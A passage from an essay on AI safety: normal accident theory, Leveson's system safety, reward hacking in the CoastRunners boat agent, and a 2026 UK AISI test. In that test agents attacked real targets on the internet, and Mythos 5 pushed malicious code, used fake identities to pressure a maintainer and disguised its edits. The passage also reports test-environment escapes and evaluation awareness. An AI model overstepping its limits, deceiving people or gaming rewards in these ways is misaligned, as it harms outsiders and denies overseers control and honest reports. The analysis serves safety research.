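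A developer can instead host a model for a few months before publishing its weights. Faults that arise in ordinary use would then appear while the developer can still withdraw the model. But hosting does not reveal what people will do with the weights, or whether they can remove the safeguards with a little extra training.

Publishing a model benefits users because nobody can then take it away from them or change it without their knowledge. A hospital can keep using exactly the version it tested, but for the same reason it has to find out about newly discovered faults and install the corrected version itself.

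### Staff as the first users

Staged release is still standard for hosted models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a review before a model moves from research to use by the company's staff, and again before public release. Staff make good first users because the company knows who they are and can easily ask them what went wrong, but they are not typical users. Breck and colleagues criticised a team at Google for relying on its own members' use of a product, a practice that did little to protect people very different from them.

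A small first stage also limits harm less reliably for an agent than for a web page. In Google's example, a faulty version that receives 5% of the traffic does 5% of the damage it would do in a full release. Google notes that this calculation covers only failed requests and not, for example, a data leak. An agent released to just one employee could leak the entire customer database on the first day if it had access to it.

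Engineers can avoid some of this risk by sending the new version a copy of the real traffic and discarding its answers. This works well for a chatbot, but discarding an agent's final report does not undo the e-mails it sent or the invoices it paid. The company has to block those actions or build a realistic copy of the systems the agent uses.

The most capable models may need their first check before even staff use them. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face from a test environment, and the research model whose escape led to the company's second training pause was not yet in public use either. Reviews before release could not have prevented these incidents, so the company also needs limits and monitoring during training and testing.

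## Harm from systems that do not malfunction

Limits, monitors and rollback help most when a system departs from its specification, and much less when the specification itself leads to harm, because there may be no departure to detect. The eighth assumption of the tool-reliability framing is that harm comes from malfunction. Safety engineers had doubted this for decades before ISO 21448 gave carmakers a standard for hazards in systems that work as designed.

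### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. The valve's indicator light in the control room went out, so the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only that a signal to close had been sent. Another instrument suggested that the system held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Each of these problems was minor, and nobody had foreseen the combination.

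Perrow argued that such accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that operators can neither foresee nor observe directly. In a tightly coupled system, events follow one another too quickly for operators to intervene.

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple interactions** | Post office | Dam |
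| **Complex interactions** | University | Nuclear plant |

Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent. Complexity requires operators who are free to investigate and improvise, while tight coupling requires operators who immediately carry out a rehearsed response. Perrow thought no organisation could do both well, and wanted society to give up nuclear power.

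Extra safety devices do not necessarily make a system safer, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, the builders added metal plates as a late safety measure. In 1966 one came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, applied normal accident theory to narrow AI systems. Nobody can fully inspect a neural network, so operators may not know which component caused a failure or recognise a near miss. Trading programs, cyberattack tools and weapons also react to each other faster than people can intervene. Maas cites the fear of a "flash war", in which rival military systems escalate a conflict much as trading programs accelerated the flash crash. Monitors, fail-safes and tripwires can fail without anyone noticing, and people who trust them may take more risks.

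The theory does not apply equally to all AI. Software that advises judges on sentences can be badly biased, but courts act slowly enough that somebody has time to check its output for errors. For systems that act too fast for such checks, Maas suggests loosening the coupling, limiting a system's speed or autonomy outside its intended setting, sharing incident reports, and using varied AI designs so that they do not all fail together. Maas calls these ideas largely speculative. Varying the designs has become harder because many products now run on the same few general-purpose models.

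Perrow's theory is better at showing where to expect accidents than how many. Commercial flying, for example, is fast and complicated, yet fatal accidents have become very rare. The theory is difficult to refute because its supporters can always say that a safe system has not had its accident yet.

### The Mars Polar Lander

Perrow's accidents usually start with something small that breaks, such as the valve at Three Mile Island. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went further in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), arguing that accidents can happen when every component works as specified. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. The spacecraft sent no data during its descent, so investigators had to reconstruct the most likely sequence:

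1. About 1,500 metres above the ground, the lander unfolded its legs. The jolt made the sensors in the legs briefly signal a touchdown.
2. The software stored this signal.
3. At 40 metres, the software began to act on touchdown signals. It found the stored one and switched off the engines.

The lander was then falling at about 13 metres per second. Gravity on Mars is about 3.7 m/s², so it would have hit the ground at

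√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second

which is about nine times the planned landing speed.

The sensors had not failed; engineers knew that unfolding the legs could produce false signals. The software met its written requirements, which did not mention those signals. A test of the legs might have revealed the problem, but technicians had wired the sensors wrongly and did not repeat the whole test after correcting the wiring. More reliable sensors or more careful programming would not have prevented the crash.

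Leveson therefore treats safety as a matter of control. For each command in a system, engineers ask whether it would be dangerous if it were missing, came in the wrong situation, came too early or too late, or lasted too long or not long enough. The command to switch off the lander's engines is dangerous if it comes too early, so the designers can make a rule to discard any touchdown signal from before the final metres of the descent. They can write this rule without knowing what might cause a false signal.

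In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) illustrates two of Leveson's lessons with his own examples. High reliability is not sufficient for safety, because an accurate face-recognition system can help a government persecute people reliably. Nor is it necessary, since weather forecasts are often wrong, but flying is still safe because pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes.

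### The boat that would not race

AI researchers had their own example by 2016. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent OpenAI had trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. People understand that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress, and OpenAI used those points as the reward.

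The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored about 20% higher on average than human players. Amodei and his colleagues had just named this problem reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose.

A test of reliability would have approved of this agent, since it got a high score again and again. More skill can also make the problem worse. Suppose a boat that races properly hits 8 easy targets a minute, while the lagoon offers 12 a minute to a boat with perfect timing:

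- A boat that times half of its turns correctly gets 6 targets a minute in the lagoon, so racing pays better.
- A boat that times 90% of them correctly gets 10.8 a minute in the lagoon, so it stops racing.

Better steering alone turns a boat that races into one that doesn't, even though the reward is the same. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found sudden changes of this kind in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). In one of their traffic simulations, the reward was the cars' average speed. The more capable models learned to stop cars from joining a motorway, so the traffic already on it moved quickly while the other cars waited.

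The designer can easily fix the boat race by rewarding progress along the course, but this kind of problem is much harder to fix when nobody can measure the real aim. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users for a similar reason, because OpenAI used their thumbs-up ratings as a proxy for good advice.

### A test that reached real people

The boat agent had no information about what its designers wanted beyond the points. Language models have much more, because they learn from text about what people consider acceptable, so it was reasonable to hope that they would avoid harmful shortcuts without being explicitly told to.

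In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing how well seven models could attack computer networks. Each agent had to solve a challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

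In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its first security alert and found no evidence of real-world harm. It also wrote that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases because people were vigilant, rather than because of a technical barrier.

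The conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the most the models could do. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, which had seemed unnecessary with models trained to behave well. It also had no monitor designed to watch the runs in real time. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed.

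That mistake was an ordinary fault, but it cannot explain every case, because some agents acted this way even though they had the instructions they needed. The runs also affected each other, as Perrow might have expected. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

According to AISI, the agent did all this to complete its task. Nothing had malfunctioned, judged only by what the prompt asked for. Avižienis and colleagues would put the fault in the specification, which did not rule out attacks on strangers. But a longer list of prohibitions might not have been enough. AISI's researchers replayed the scenario in simulations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that the model frequently concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently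 attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so the problem was not simply that it lacked information.

Anthropic first said that the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about testing capable agents safely, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported. In October, Anthropic published a detailed response, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which confirmed that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. The company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

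Newer Claude models attacked less often in the simulations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they also remarked more often that they were being tested, and that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. By contrast, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two of its predecessors.

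Other evidence is more reassuring. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and confirmed no cases. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems, and no others as serious. Most of those runs probably gave the model no way to reach a real system, so these figures do not show that the risk is four in 481 million. Anthropic also used Claude to review the suspicious transcripts, so the search could have missed whatever Claude tends to overlook.

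Rates from planned tests need the same care. Suppose a tester runs a model through 25 scenarios, many times each, and the model cheats on its task in 4% of runs. That figure depends on which scenarios the tester chose, so it does not show how often the model cheats in ordinary use. It also does not measure harm, because skipping a tedious check and falsifying a safety record both count as cheating. The average can hide a problem confined to one scenario. A model that always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others has a rate of 4%, and so does a model that cheats in 4% of its runs of every scenario. An operator could avoid one kind of task with the first model but would have to check everything the second one does.

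### Is AI still a tool?

Some researchers conclude that the tool framing is obsolete because models now pursue goals. Unlike a robot arm, which doesn't look for a way around its fence, an agent that searches for any route to its objective may treat a safeguard as one more obstacle. Yudkowsky and others had predicted this in the earlier dispute about tools and agents. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that control is enough without alignment, where alignment means that the model itself reliably acts as people intend.

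AISI's test supports part of this argument. Mythos 5 planned over many steps, deceived people and concealed what it had done, none of which fits the idea of a malfunctioning tool. But AISI set the objective, and nothing in the incident report suggests that the model had any goal beyond completing the challenge. When a model pursues an assigned task by unacceptable means, engineers can respond by narrowing its tasks and permissions. A model with lasting goals of its own would be more dangerous, because it might hide them from one task to the next, but the 2026 incidents are much weaker evidence of such goals.

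Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology thinks it is a mistake to judge a model apart from its setting. In 2022 Dobbe drew seven lessons for AI from system safety, the branch of engineering that Leveson helped to shape. Dobbe's 2025 brief responds to the first *International AI Safety Report*, which defined an AI system as models plus components such as filters and user interfaces. Dobbe objects that this definition leaves out the people who use the system, their training and the rules they work under. A filter can make a model's output more reliable, but nobody can tell whether the output is safe without knowing where it will be used.

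Dobbe concludes from this that "safe general-purpose AI" is an "oxymoron". Safety requirements come from a particular use, such as prescribing drugs in a hospital, and engineers then work out what each component has to do. The developer of a general-purpose model starts instead with a component that has no particular use. Dobbe also cites Leveson's "curse of flexibility". Because software has few physical limits, companies keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands what it should do or, more importantly, what it should not do. Dobbe would rather use simpler models in many safety-critical settings.

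This explains much of what went wrong at AISI, where the setting included an open internet connection and no live monitoring, but it does not explain why models behaved so differently in that setting. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in nine of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). If the two models had been equally likely to do so, and the runs had been independent, a gap at least this large in that direction would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The runs were not fully independent, since some agents used what others had left behind, but the behaviour was also especially prominent in Mythos 5 in the later simulations. Anyone choosing a model for a hospital would want to know about this difference before designing the rest of the system.

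In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the view that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and argue that this does not require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They do not expect AI to stop improving, but they distinguish a system's capability from its power to change its surroundings, and want people to limit that power. Many of the methods they recommend, such as fail-safes, circuit breakers, and restricting access to what a task requires, are familiar from older engineering.

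Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to be cautious where mistakes are expensive. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make. They argue that the market rewarded safety in self-driving cars, where Waymo was careful and became the leader, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit this reasoning could fail if a single company became powerful enough to cause a catastrophe before it went out of business, and they leave out military AI.

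*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. A slow start would give institutions time to adapt, but it would not show that the same controls will still work on later systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by calling AI "normal" they do not mean it is unimportant. They argue that test scores make AI look more useful than it is, because the tasks that are easiest to measure tend to be the least like professional work. Their main defence against catastrophe is resilience, which is society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They think drastic measures against a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

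### What would settle the dispute

All of these positions allow limits on what an agent can reach, and an engineer could combine Dobbe's analysis with Narayanan and Kapoor's controls. They differ most on whether outside controls will be enough for more capable models.

The July test cannot settle that question because the most relevant controls were missing or switched off. AISI reports that no agent tried to break out of the sandbox, the isolated environment that protected AISI's other systems, but OpenAI's models did break out of a test environment the same month. It would be hard to argue that control is sufficient without alignment if agents repeatedly defeated well-designed barriers and monitors together. The case for ordinary engineering would be stronger if serious incidents kept tracing back to open connections and missing monitors.

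Researchers can also separate a model's effect from its setting's by testing several models in several settings, with and without internet access or a warning that outsiders are real. If the same models misbehave in almost every setting, developers need to change the models. If nearly every model behaves badly in some settings and well in others, Dobbe's approach is more useful. The evidence from 2026 suggests that both the model and the setting matter. These experiments would have to count mistakes in the models' reasoning as well as their actions, since Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder.

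Another disagreement is about timing. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's economic and social effects to take decades, and predicted that AI would not clearly outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. These predictions are useful because they can be proved wrong. A maintainer's refusal to approve one piece of malicious code is too little evidence to judge the prediction about persuasion.

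AISI's conduct shows how hard it is to judge whether institutions can keep up. It said that open internet access had been an acceptable risk with earlier models, but admitted that it had not revisited this decision quickly enough as models improved. If a specialist in testing AI can fall behind, other organisations probably will too. But AISI also contained the incident within an hour of discovering it, published an account a week later and began to tighten its controls, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor hope institutions will respond. It could do so because the attacks had failed, and learning from incidents works much less well if the first serious one succeeds.

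### Is AI safety a branch of safety engineering?

If a system that works as specified can still cause harm, engineers may not be the right people to define AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that engineers should not define it. They want the field to include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They compare this definition with two narrower ones, one covering only catastrophes from future systems and the other covering only work that uses the methods of safety engineering.

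Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge each definition by whether it explains what existing AI safety research has in common and whether adopting it would help reduce harm. The engineering definition covers the boat race, which they treat as a case of identifying and analysing a hazard. It excludes philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power, and some proposals for licensing large models. Funders who used this definition would reject such work because of its method, even if it would prevent more harm than the engineering projects they supported. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that harm from autonomous agents has no counterpart in traditional safety engineering.

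The argument holds only against a narrow idea of engineering, and Leveson's is much wider. Her description of system safety, which Dobbe quotes, includes political processes, the interests of managers, and the "certification and licensing of critical employees and systems". Licensing a model would easily fit this description. The question of whether a capable agent would seek power fits less well, because a hazard analysis usually starts with a particular system, and philosophers were asking this question before anyone had built such a system.

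The broad definition also has a weakness, because it defines which research belongs to the field but not how to compare projects. Funders still have to choose between, for example, research on biased hiring software and research on escaped agents. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want them to choose by how much harm each project would prevent. Nobody can yet estimate that well for general-purpose models, so a funder's choice will depend partly on whether they expect outside controls to hold.
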